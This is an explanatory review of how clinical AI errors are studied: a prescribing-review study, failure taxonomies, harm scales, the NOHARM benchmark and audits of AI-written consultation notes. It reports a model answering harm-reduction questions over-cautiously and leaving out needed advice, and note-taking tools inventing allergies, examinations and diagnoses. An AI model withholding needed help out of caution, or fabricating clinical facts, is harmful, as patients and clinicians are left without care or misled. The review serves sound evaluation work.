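Normand and colleagues give an unusually full account of failures on real records. They drew 300 patients from a test set of 200,000 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. A hundred matched a known indicator of risky prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Another hundred matched no indicator but were similar in age, number of medicines and contact with their GP. The last hundred also matched no indicator, and the team chose them so that the model had flagged half. The team then dropped 23 patients for poor data, leaving 277. Because the sample is enriched, its raw error rates do not describe the general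 population.

One clinician marked the reviews by the model, gpt-oss-120b, at three levels, and a case moved on to the next level only if it passed:

| Question | Passed |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag the patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 |
| Did it get all the problems right? | 121 of 206 |
| Did it propose the right remedy? | 71 of 121 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with a problem that it flagged, was thus 100%. It also correctly flagged no problem in 59 of the 71 patients who had none. Those 59, plus the 71 patients with a problem for whom the model gave the right remedy, make up the 130 fully correct reviews (46.9%). Of the 85 patients who failed at the second level, 57 had at least one listed problem that the clinician rejected. For the other 28, every listed problem was correct but the list was incomplete.

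The team then read every review that contained an error and developed categories as it went. The 178 failures came from 148 patients, and each of the five causes covers several observable failure modes:

| Presumed cause | Failures | Some of the failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Acting before gathering information (42); missing a safety concern (9) |
| Guideline not adjusted to the patient | 49 | Ignoring frailty or end-of-life care; applying thresholds too rigidly |
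| Misunderstanding how care works | 30 | Treating deliberate two-tablet doses as duplicates; misreading what a record implies |
| Wrong facts | 25 | Inventing a drug's contents (5); using the wrong clinical threshold (11) |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Skipping a necessary check (12); stopping a drug abruptly (4); stopping treatment with no replacement (4) |

One of the patients was a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity who took a combined contraceptive pill. The model recommended stopping the pill before discussing alternatives, which would have left her with no contraception in the meantime. The team classified this error as an unsafe route.

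Another failure involved a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and no insulin on her record. The model recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes can't live without insulin, so she must already have been getting it, probably from a hospital whose prescriptions don't appear in the GP's record. The team attributed the error to a misunderstanding of how care works, but one could equally attribute it to the incomplete record.

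The clinician used a World Health Organization scale to grade the harm that would have resulted if someone had followed the advice. The grades were no harm for 48.3% of the failures, mild harm for 43.5% and moderate harm for 7.5%. One failure was potentially severe and none was likely to be fatal. These percentages fit a total of 147 rather than 178, and 147 is also the number of patients whose reviews were not fully correct, so the clinician may have graded patients rather than single failures. Normand and colleagues caution that adjusting long-term medicines may offer fewer chances to do serious harm than emergency decisions do. The grades therefore don't show how much harm could result when a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain.

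Scores were lower for more complex patients. The correlation was −0.25 with age and −0.28 with both the number of medicines and the number of long-term conditions. These three measures are correlated with each other, and none had a significant effect once the team controlled for the other two. Together they explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so complexity helps identify a group of patients on whom the model does worse but doesn't account for most of the failures.

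The study's main weakness is that it relied on one clinician. That clinician disagreed with the prescribing indicators for 22 of 73 patients, which may have been good judgement, but no second clinician checked. At least one of the clinician's decisions looks questionable. The model recommended a statin for a woman with heart disease, and the clinician marked this wrong because her ten-year risk score was below the treatment threshold, even though that score is meant for people who don't yet have heart disease.

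The clinician first judged from each record alone whether it contained enough information, then marked the model's review with the review on the screen. Normand and colleagues estimated how much seeing the review influenced the marking. When they ran the model ten times on each patient, it again flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged before, but again left unflagged only 62.9% of the others. At those rates, a new run would match the clinician's verdicts on whether there was a problem for about 88% of the 277 patients. The clinician agreed with the run on the screen for 95.7%. The two figures should have been about the same if the verdicts had depended only on the patients, so the gap of eight points suggests that the clinician sometimes went along with the model.

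Across repeated runs for the same patient, the best and worst scores from an automated marker differed by an average of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. So another run would have produced a different set of failures, and perhaps different proportions in the five categories.

The records held coded entries without the doctors' free-text notes, so both the model and the clinician often had to guess why a patient was taking a drug.

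### Why the cause is harder to establish than the mode

The ramipril case shows that the obvious explanation for a failure can be wrong. Normand and colleagues had explained in the prompt that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose, so the model must have failed to apply this information. A developer who accepted the obvious explanation, that the model didn't know doctors combine tablets to make up a dose, would add information the prompt already contained.

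The largest category, overconfidence, also has an alternative explanation in the prompt, which required specific actions and ruled out simply referring the patient to a specialist. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this push for decisiveness may have contributed to the failures. The prompt even included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good intervention. The one potentially severe failure was that same advice, given for a 76-year-old woman who probably needed verapamil to control her heart rate. Rerunning the same patients with a prompt that allows "find out why she takes this first" as an answer would take little effort. If most of the 42 premature actions disappeared, the prompt would be the better explanation.

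The counts also depend on where the coder draws the line between categories. In 12 of the 23 "unsafe route" failures, the model should have gathered information first, which closely matches the definition of the main failure mode under overconfidence. Counting those 12 as overconfidence would raise that category from 51 to 63 and lower "unsafe route" from 23 to 11.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much sorting choices can affect the results, using maths problems rather than medical ones. A language model checked 1,546 wrong answers for evidence of several failure categories, and half of the answers fitted more than one. Each answer then went into the first category that matched. Depending on the order of the categories, the share of failures in which a model had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped it ranged from 26% to 76%. A team can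 guard against this by allowing several labels per failure and reporting how often they overlap. The wording of the definitions also mattered. The labelling model barely agreed with a human reader at first (kappa 0.15), but reached 0.64 when it received the same instructions as the human. Two humans reached 0.66 with each other.

A model's written reasoning, where Liu, Liu and Wright looked for the causes of errors, may not be what produced its answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically important details in exam questions. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. For example, when asked how to prevent *chronic* mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B reasoned about the acute kind and recommended the same drug as before the change.

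Clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the altered questions they reviewed, so keeping it was not in itself a mistake. But a coder who read the reasoning would be analysing an account of a different question. The 72.9% figure comes from small open models, several of them from 2024. The researchers couldn't see the commercial models' reasoning, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to today's best models.

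*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study in which Afolabi and colleagues removed one step at a time from a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. Removing a step changed the answer only about one time in ten. Some of the other steps may have mattered if a later step repeated them, but the result is further evidence that a coder can't assume the first faulty step caused the wrong answer.

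Faulty reasoning can also lead to the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, in a test on 150 MedQA questions, the reasoning behind correct answers often had less influence on the answer than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Liu, Liu and Wright call cases where bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer "silent failures", and note that their taxonomy misses them because they coded only wrong answers. For example, a model might correctly send a pregnant woman with a severe headache to hospital because she also mentioned a fall, then tell another pregnant woman with a severe headache to rest because she hasn't fallen. Coders who read a sample of the correct answers might notice the faulty reasoning before it leads to a wrong one.

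## Grading errors by the harm they could do

Sorting a model's failures by type shows which type is most common, but that type may also be the least dangerous. To decide what to fix first, someone has to judge what could happen to a patient who followed each wrong answer.

### Severity scales

WHO's *The conceptual framework for the international classification for patient safety* (2009) has five degrees of harm. In shortened form, with invented examples of bad advice, they are:

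| Degree | Meaning | Advice that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, and no treatment needed | Take a vitamin that does nothing |
| Mild | Mild or short-lived symptoms, and little or no extra treatment | Use a cream that brings on a rash |
| Moderate | Further treatment, a longer hospital stay or lasting harm | Sit out a bladder infection until it reaches the kidneys |
| Severe | Life-saving or major treatment, a shortened life or major lasting harm | Wait to see if the signs of a stroke go away |
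| Death | The incident probably caused the death or brought it forward | Treat a heart attack as indigestion |

WHO wrote these definitions for incidents that had already happened, so the person grading knew the outcome. A clinician who grades a model's answer has to predict it. In the case of the woman who is 35 weeks pregnant, has a severe headache and is told to rest, the headache may well pass and the advice do no harm. But if she has pre-eclampsia, she could have a seizure and die. Two careful clinicians could grade the same answer "none" and "death" because one had the most likely outcome in mind and the other the worst. The team therefore needs to specify in its written rules which outcome to use. The worst outcome that a clinician would consider realistic is probably the better choice, because rare disasters would not show up in grades based on the most likely outcome. The team would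 also need to estimate separately how often that worst outcome would follow.

Some scales are much coarser. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) divides errors in clinical notes into major and minor, which is quick but doesn't distinguish an error that could cause a week in hospital from one that could cause a death. Other scales count more kinds of harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) has a panel of language models grade answers on seven dimensions, including psychological harm, economic harm and harm to the patient's autonomy. A purely medical scale would miss these harms, which matter to someone whom a chatbot has frightened into paying for a scan.

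### Combining severity with likelihood

Risk combines how bad an outcome is with how likely it is. The simplest way to rank errors by risk is to give each degree of harm a weight and multiply it by the error's rate. Suppose a model makes a mild error in 30 of every 1,000 messages and a severe one in 2 of every 1,000. If a mild error has a weight of 1, the ranking depends on the weight of a severe one:

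| Error | Rate per 1,000 | Risk score if severe = 10 | Risk score if severe = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Severe | 2 | 20 | 200 |

If a severe outcome is weighted 10 times as heavily as a mild one, the team should fix the mild error first. With a weight of 100, the severe error comes first by a wide margin. The order changes at a weight of 15 (30 divided by 2), so the team doesn't need to agree on an exact weight. It only has to decide whether one severe outcome is worse than fifteen mild ones, which most people would find easier.

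Chance can also change the order in which errors rank. If the team saw 2 severe errors in 1,000 test messages, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. With a weight of 10, the severe error's score could be anywhere from about 2 to 70. The team would need to test more high-risk cases before it could trust the ranking.

The likelihood of harm depends on how often the model makes the error, how likely the patient is to follow the advice, and how likely the bad outcome is to occur if they do. Absurd advice may do less damage than plausible advice of the same severity, since fewer people will act on it.

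The weights express how much worse one outcome is than another, and a developer has no special expertise in judging that. A developer also has an interest in giving a low weight to whatever errors the model still makes. It is better for patients and carers, who would bear the harm, to set the weights together with clinicians who know what each outcome involves, before anyone sees the results. The team should also publish the error rate for each degree of harm, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

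Any weighted total also allows a large enough reduction in rashes to offset an additional death. A team that finds this unacceptable can set a separate limit on severe errors that applies regardless of improvements elsewhere.

### How NOHARM grades advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues applied a harm scale to every action that a model might plausibly recommend (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025). They published the NOHARM benchmark in December 2025 and revised it heavily in June and July 2026.

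Wu and colleagues describe a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction. Gemini's plan, at least in the abridged form printed in the paper, seems to contain both an error of commission, recommending a dangerous infusion, and an error of omission, leaving out the allergy referral.

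The cases come from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Doctors picked 149 recent ones from ten specialties and changed details that could identify the patient. A case stayed in the set only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations. The final set has ten cases per specialty. A language model then proposed 20 small changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, and specialists chose ten that should not affect the right advice.

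That makes 1,100 tasks, but versions of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. At the reported correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, they provide only about as much information as 116 to 183 independent tasks. Wu and colleagues, who report the correlation, account for this in their margins of error.

To list the possible actions, the team asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on each case. Merging the duplicates among 17,278 suggestions left 4,249 management options, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three doctors rated every option without seeing each other's ratings, which gives the 12,747 ratings. They used a nine-point scale that combines an established method for judging whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms with WHO's definitions of severity:

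| Score | The action is | The error is | Severity of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

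For a simple bladder infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and telling the patient when to come back. Prescribing opioids or sending the patient to an emergency department is inappropriate. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, to moderate.

The model under test writes a free-text plan without access to the list of options. Two judge models then extract the recommended actions and match them to the list. On 1,410 labels, the judges agreed with three physicians about as well (kappa 0.80) as the physicians agreed with each other (0.78).

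### The measures

Recall and precision, the measures from the older work on doctors' notes, also apply to advice. Recall falls when a model omits appropriate actions, and precision falls when it recommends inappropriate ones. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24, and combine the two measures into an F1 score.

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 7. Their weights are 24, 8, 1 and 1, or 34 in total. A model recommends all of them except the one with a score of 9, and adds one mildly inappropriate action. Then

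$$R = \frac{8+1+1}{34} \approx 0.29, \qquad P = \frac{10}{10+1} \approx 0.91, \qquad F_1 \approx 0.44$$

The model covered three of the four actions but gets less than a third of the recall credit because it missed the most important one.

Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest ones at which the ranking of the models became stable. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't involve judging how many mild harms are as bad as a severe one, so a hospital shouldn't adopt the weight of 24 as its own measure of how bad a severe error is. In an earlier 2026 version, any answer with a severe error also scored zero for the whole case. This hardly changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.99), so the models with the most severe errors mostly did badly even without that rule.

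The December 2025 version had different headline measures. *Completeness* was the share of needed care that a model recommended, *Restraint* was how well it avoided unneeded recommendations, and *Safety* was how well it avoided harm of both kinds, weighted by severity. Weighted recall and precision now measure roughly what Completeness and Restraint did.

That version also used the *number needed to harm* (NNH), the average number of cases per case with potential severe harm. If $p$ is the share of cases with at least one severe error, then

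$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p}$$

so a higher number is better. Doctors know the term from drug trials, where it means something slightly different: the number of patients who must take a drug for one more of them to come to harm than would have without it. NOHARM's version subtracts nothing for the harm that patients would have suffered anyway.

### What the tests found

The July 2026 version covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with potential severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, which corresponds to an NNH of about 34 for the best system and 4 for the worst. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. (In *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (2026), Lazarus gives the share of omissions as 76.6%, but that figure dates from the December 2025 version.)

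Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases (an NNH of less than 3), which was worse than every model. All its errors are omissions, so about 37 cases in 100 must contain an action that all three doctors considered critical, and a severe omission is impossible in the other 63. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions too, it left out a critical action in about 20 of those 37 cases, a much higher rate than its overall severe error rate of 24.6%.

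Doing better than this control, which represents doing nothing, is a low bar. The patients already had a doctor who had asked a specialist for help, so someone was going to act. Still, the control shows that a model can't become safe just by saying less.

*IatroBench* scores harm from omission separately, from 0 to 4. In its tests, published in April 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 on ten emergency scenarios but 1.8 on nine about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous. Anthropic's Opus averaged 0.7 on those nine. On one of them, GPT-5.2 received the worst possible score. GPT-5.2 may have answered more cautiously because the subject seemed risky, which would reduce errors of commission but increase omissions. An analyst who counted only wrong statements would have judged these answers safe.

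Length and prompting also affect omissions. In NOHARM, longer answers had better recall, and general-purpose models performed best only when instructed to be complete. Patients rarely write such an instruction, so a team testing a patient-facing model should look at its scores without one.

Scores on other benchmarks poorly predict how often the best models make severe errors. In the June 2026 version, which included 28 models, those scores typically explained 53% of the variation in severe-error rates across all models, but only 9% within the better half.

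### Newer results and rival claims

Companies now advertise their NOHARM scores. AMBOSS, in *Independent benchmark* (2026), identifies its own tool as the one with the 2.9% rate and gives the tool's F1 as 86.15%. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the clinical tools' severe-error rates, so ranking first on that measure means little. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, reports that his company's tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenEvidence, a competitor, disputes Doximity's score. Its chief executive told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not let an AI with a perfect memory ask for a "re-test". Wu and colleagues do report that one product's makers requested a repeat because the makers had been updating the system during the test, and their paper gives both results.

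Memorised answers would be a serious problem, since 30% of the cases are public. To see how cheating would affect scores, the team built two systems that had access to the public answers. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed this pattern.

The clinical tools' lead over general-purpose models may not hold in other studies. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study at NYU Langone in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 100 questions from physicians. Graders considered safety as well as correctness, completeness and clarity. A hospital choosing between products would do better to test them on its own cases than to rely on either ranking.

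*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a different safety benchmark from Cortico Health, tests more recent models. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models with 73.5, but the test could not distinguish it from the next four, which include Claude Fable 5.1 (71.1) and GPT-6 Astra (68.8). The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at −116.6, which was worse than the benchmark's control. That control escalates every patient to more urgent care, whereas NOHARM's recommends nothing. It would help to include both controls, because a model that sends everyone to hospital would beat the control that recommends nothing but could still be useless.

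Repeating the test after an update is cheap. A full run costs roughly $125 to $400 for a large model, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts NOHARM.

### What doctors left out of the AI's advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American doctors in general medicine, family medicine and emergency care. In April 2026 each doctor wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The judge models marked all 606 plans the same way they marked the language models' answers.

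Doctors wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but frontier models working alone did better still. Some doctors never used the AI they had. Those who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better plan. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor then left out. If the doctors had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone, so they must have known things it missed.

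It isn't clear why the doctors left so much out. A doctor may have skimmed the answer, disagreed with it, or taken an action for granted and not written it down. In the June version, doctors' errors involved counselling more often than the models' errors did, and a doctor might well counsel a patient aloud without writing it in the plan. The comparison between doctors who used the AI and those who didn't is also weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions, because the doctors chose whether to use it.

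The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake and sent patients faulty AI drafts without correcting them. A clinician placed between the model and the patient can therefore let bad advice through or lose good advice.

### Objections to the scores

NOHARM grades the harm that could result if someone followed a model's advice, but no patient received any of that advice. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American organization, separates near misses, which never reach the patient, from incidents that reach the patient without causing harm and from those that cause harm. A pharmacist may catch a wrong dose, for example, or a patient may refuse it. Wu and colleagues therefore warn against reading their percentages as rates of real events. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) makes the similar point that studies in which models match clinicians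 on written cases don't establish safety in real care.

This objection counts against reading 24.6% as a forecast, but it doesn't make the grades useless. Before release there are no real outcomes to count, and waiting for them would expose patients to the errors. The objection is also weaker for models that patients use directly, because there is no pharmacist or doctor to catch the mistake. A bigger limitation for these models is that doctors wrote NOHARM's questions. The cases are mostly low-urgency problems in outpatients, and a doctor has already picked out the relevant facts, so NOHARM doesn't measure how often a model would harm a patient who describes chest pain badly.

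The list of options is fixed, so a model gets no credit for a good recommendation that isn't on it. More worryingly, the model gets no penalty for a dangerous one, since precision counts only the recommendations that match an option. The eight models that supplied the options date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may make mistakes that aren't on the list. Omissions are less affected because the list already includes the actions that specialists consider necessary. The benchmark may therefore miss some errors of commission and overstate the share of omissions. The judges can also mark an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Doctors could check how much harm the benchmark misses by reading the unmatched recommendations from a sample of answers and grading any that look harmful.

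*Doctors disagree about severity.* Wu and colleagues report that the raters agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options, but they count ratings as agreeing if they fall within three points of the scale. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one doctor thinks leaving the action out would do mild harm and another thinks the harm would be severe. Agreement falls to 84% under a stricter measure, which requires all three doctors to give the same score or only one to differ by a single point, and even a single point can be the difference between moderate and severe harm.

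Requiring severe ratings to be unanimous keeps one alarmed doctor from inflating the results. But an omission that two out of three doctors consider severe then counts as moderate, with a third of the weight of a severe error. A cautious team could calculate the severe-error rate twice, once counting only the options that every doctor rated severe and once counting any option that at least one doctor did. If the model is acceptable by the first rate but not the second, more doctors should rate the disputed options before anyone decides whether to release it.

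## Invented and missing facts in clinical summaries

Errors in a model's summary of a consultation or medical record are easier to identify than errors in medical advice, because reviewers can compare the summary with its source and don't have to agree on the best treatment. They find hallucinations by checking whether the source supports each sentence of the summary, and omissions by checking whether the summary covers each relevant sentence of the source.

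### Checking in both directions

Suppose a patient with a cough sees a doctor, and a model writes the note from a transcript:

| Said in the consultation | Written in the note | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cough started ten days ago | Cough for ten days | Correct |
| There was a fever last night | No fever | Hallucination |
| Chest X-ray if the cough lasts another two weeks | Chest X-ray arranged | Hallucination |
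| Penicillin brings on a rash | (nothing) | Omission |
| The patient watched football on Saturday | (nothing) | Not an error |

The usual error rates are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{unsupported sentences in the note}}{\text{all sentences in the note}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{\text{relevant sentences missing from the note}}{\text{all sentences in the transcript}} = \frac{1}{5}$$

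Comparing these two rates directly is misleading because they have different denominators. The omission rate depends on the length of the conversation, so five more sentences of small talk between the doctor and patient would have halved it without any change to the note.

Clinicians can also disagree about which omissions matter. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had flagged in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, and both considered 71 meaningful. Twenty-four of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians considered meaningful.

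A summary can also faithfully repeat errors in its source. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one AI note-taking tool copied 11 of 20 interpreting mistakes into its notes, and another copied 12. A reviewer who had only the interpreter's version would mark those notes correct. Some information that belongs in a note is never said aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) gives the example of how well a patient walks, which a therapist sees but a transcript doesn't contain.

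### The CREOLA study

The largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written notes is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They marked the sentences on CREOLA, a platform they had built. All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts they tested, although the paper declares no competing interests.

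The team used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date, but the method is still worth following. The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, nearly all of them mock GP consultations in which actors played the patients. In most experiments, the team changed the prompt or the workflow and generated a new set of notes. The experiments produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences to check against 49,590 transcript sentences.

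Fifty doctors marked the notes for £5 each. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The platform highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document to help them. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

The doctors found 191 sentences with hallucinations, of four types:

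| Type | What the model did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added something with no basis in the transcript | 82 |
| Negation | Denied a relevant fact, as with the fever above | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixed up topics that had nothing to do with each other | 33 |
| Causality | Gave a cause that nobody had stated | 20 |

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for colleagues or the patient. Asgari and colleagues report figures of 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for the symptoms. These can hardly be shares of one total, because the three most affected sections would then account for only 37% of it. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. Major omissions mostly concerned the current problem (55%) or the patient's background, including medicines and allergies (35%).

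In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found that hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits clustered in the plan, while omissions clustered in the physical examination findings. A reviewer with little time could therefore check the plan for invented facts and the rest of the note for missing ones.

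### Which kind of error is worse

The CREOLA totals support two opposite headlines:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Number that were major | 84 | 286 |

The omission rate was a little over twice the hallucination rate. But the average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, because the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes.

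Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, so a doctor who spots one has good reason to worry about it. But omissions made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%, and that share is what matters to a developer deciding what to fix first. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in medical advice.

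These are counts of sentences, and a patient may take several sentences to describe one symptom, so the number of missing facts is probably smaller than 286. Still, the order would reverse only if each missing fact took up more than three transcript sentences on average.

Omissions can have more potential for harm, on average, than hallucinations. An emergency physician scored the errors in Williams and colleagues' GPT-4 summaries for potential harm from 0 to 7, and omissions averaged 0.67 while hallucinations averaged 0.42. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations occurred because parts of the test notes had been blanked out to protect patients' identities, and GPT-4 filled the gaps. These wouldn't occur with the original notes, but one of them was the most dangerous error in the study. The patient had a migraine, and GPT-4 wrote that the diagnosis was vertigo, probably due to a stroke.

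### Using the counts to revise the prompt

The 1.47% hallucination rate doesn't describe any product. It pools prompts that the team kept with ones it abandoned, and apparently also includes a batch of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. The experiments are more informative one at a time:

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
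| 8: revised prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: extract the facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The revised prompt had instructions to include important negative findings, always record whether the patient had drug allergies, and write "unknown" where the status of a problem was missing. It also used a different template and no longer warned that every decision was a matter of life or death. Because these changes were made together, nobody can tell which ones helped. The fall in major omissions is probably real, but the fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance.

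In experiment 5, the model first turned the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This made every kind of error more common, and the team abandoned the method. The experiment produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinations. Perhaps the list lost the context that connected the facts, although the paper doesn't test this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that listing the facts first does help a model check a finished note for omissions.

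Another series of prompts produced notes in a fixed format for electronic records. Over four versions of the prompt, major omissions fell from 61 to none and minor ones from 130 to 54. However, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is still compatible with major omissions in up to 11% of future notes. On the study's safety scale, an error is very unlikely only if it occurs less than 1% of the time, and 25 notes are far too few to establish that.

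The team also chose its best prompts using the same 25 consultations on which it reported their results. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those consultations. A developer who revises a prompt this way should keep a separate set of consultations for the final count.

### How the marking rules change the error rate

Commercial note-taking tools still make both kinds of error. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three such tools, mostly in August 2026. Language models searched the 565 notes for errors and then tried to refute each one they found. They failed to refute at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians each reviewed a separate sample of the unrefuted errors and confirmed 20 of 21 and 12 of 12.

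Two of the tools wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another case, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, but the answer was inaudible on the recording. The note listed an aspirin allergy, which could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. None of the tools had access to a patient record, which might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

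Only 23% of these errors were omissions, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. The tools may differ, but the marking rules differ too, and Fox and colleagues measured how much these rules affect the error count. When they told a model to reject a suspected error whenever it could defensibly do so, it confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 suspected errors. With a looser instruction, the same model confirmed 79.0% of them. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

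Much of the disagreement between markers is about whether an inference counts as a hallucination, for example when a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, and the note says "likely peptic ulcer". In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a judge model mark AI notes from 100 consultations under two sets of rules. When the judge accepted only what someone had explicitly said, the hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it also accepted reasonable medical inferences and could look up medical terms, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

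The strict rule is too strict if it penalises "heartburn" as a rewording of "burning in the chest". But the researchers work for a company that sells documentation software, and a looser rule makes such software look better. Similar overall rates also don't show that the judge and the humans flagged the same sentences. An inferred diagnosis differs from a medical synonym because a note containing "likely peptic ulcer" attributes a conclusion to a doctor who may never have reached it. A safer rule would accept rewording freely but count a diagnosis, drug or test as a hallucination unless it came up in the consultation.

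### Errors in physicians' own records

Doctors also omit things from notes and record things that didn't happen, so a model's error rate should be compared with theirs. Asgari and colleagues report that, with their best prompts, the model made fewer errors and omissions than a published human rate of one error and four omissions per note. In their own comparison, however, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

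The error rate for human-written notes also depends on the marking rules. Fox and colleagues audited 53 clinician-written notes from the same collection of mock consultations that the CREOLA team used. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies, more than twice the published rate of errors and omissions combined. Comparing human and model notes is therefore only meaningful if the same people mark both sets under the same rules, without knowing which is which.

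Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, made such a comparison with real patients. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each wrote a senior doctor's first ward-round record for 256 people with acute poisoning, using the earlier notes from their hospital stay. Three senior emergency physicians marked these records and the ones that doctors had actually written:

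| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians, but the difference in fabrications was not statistically significant. One physician recorded blood-pressure drugs that the patient never received. DeepSeek attributed a scratch on the arm of a patient with depression to a skin condition that the notes didn't mention. This error could have hidden a sign of self-harm.

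The physicians may have invented fewer facts than the markers counted. They had seen the patient, but the markers compared their records with earlier notes, and so could have mistaken a genuine new observation for an invented one.

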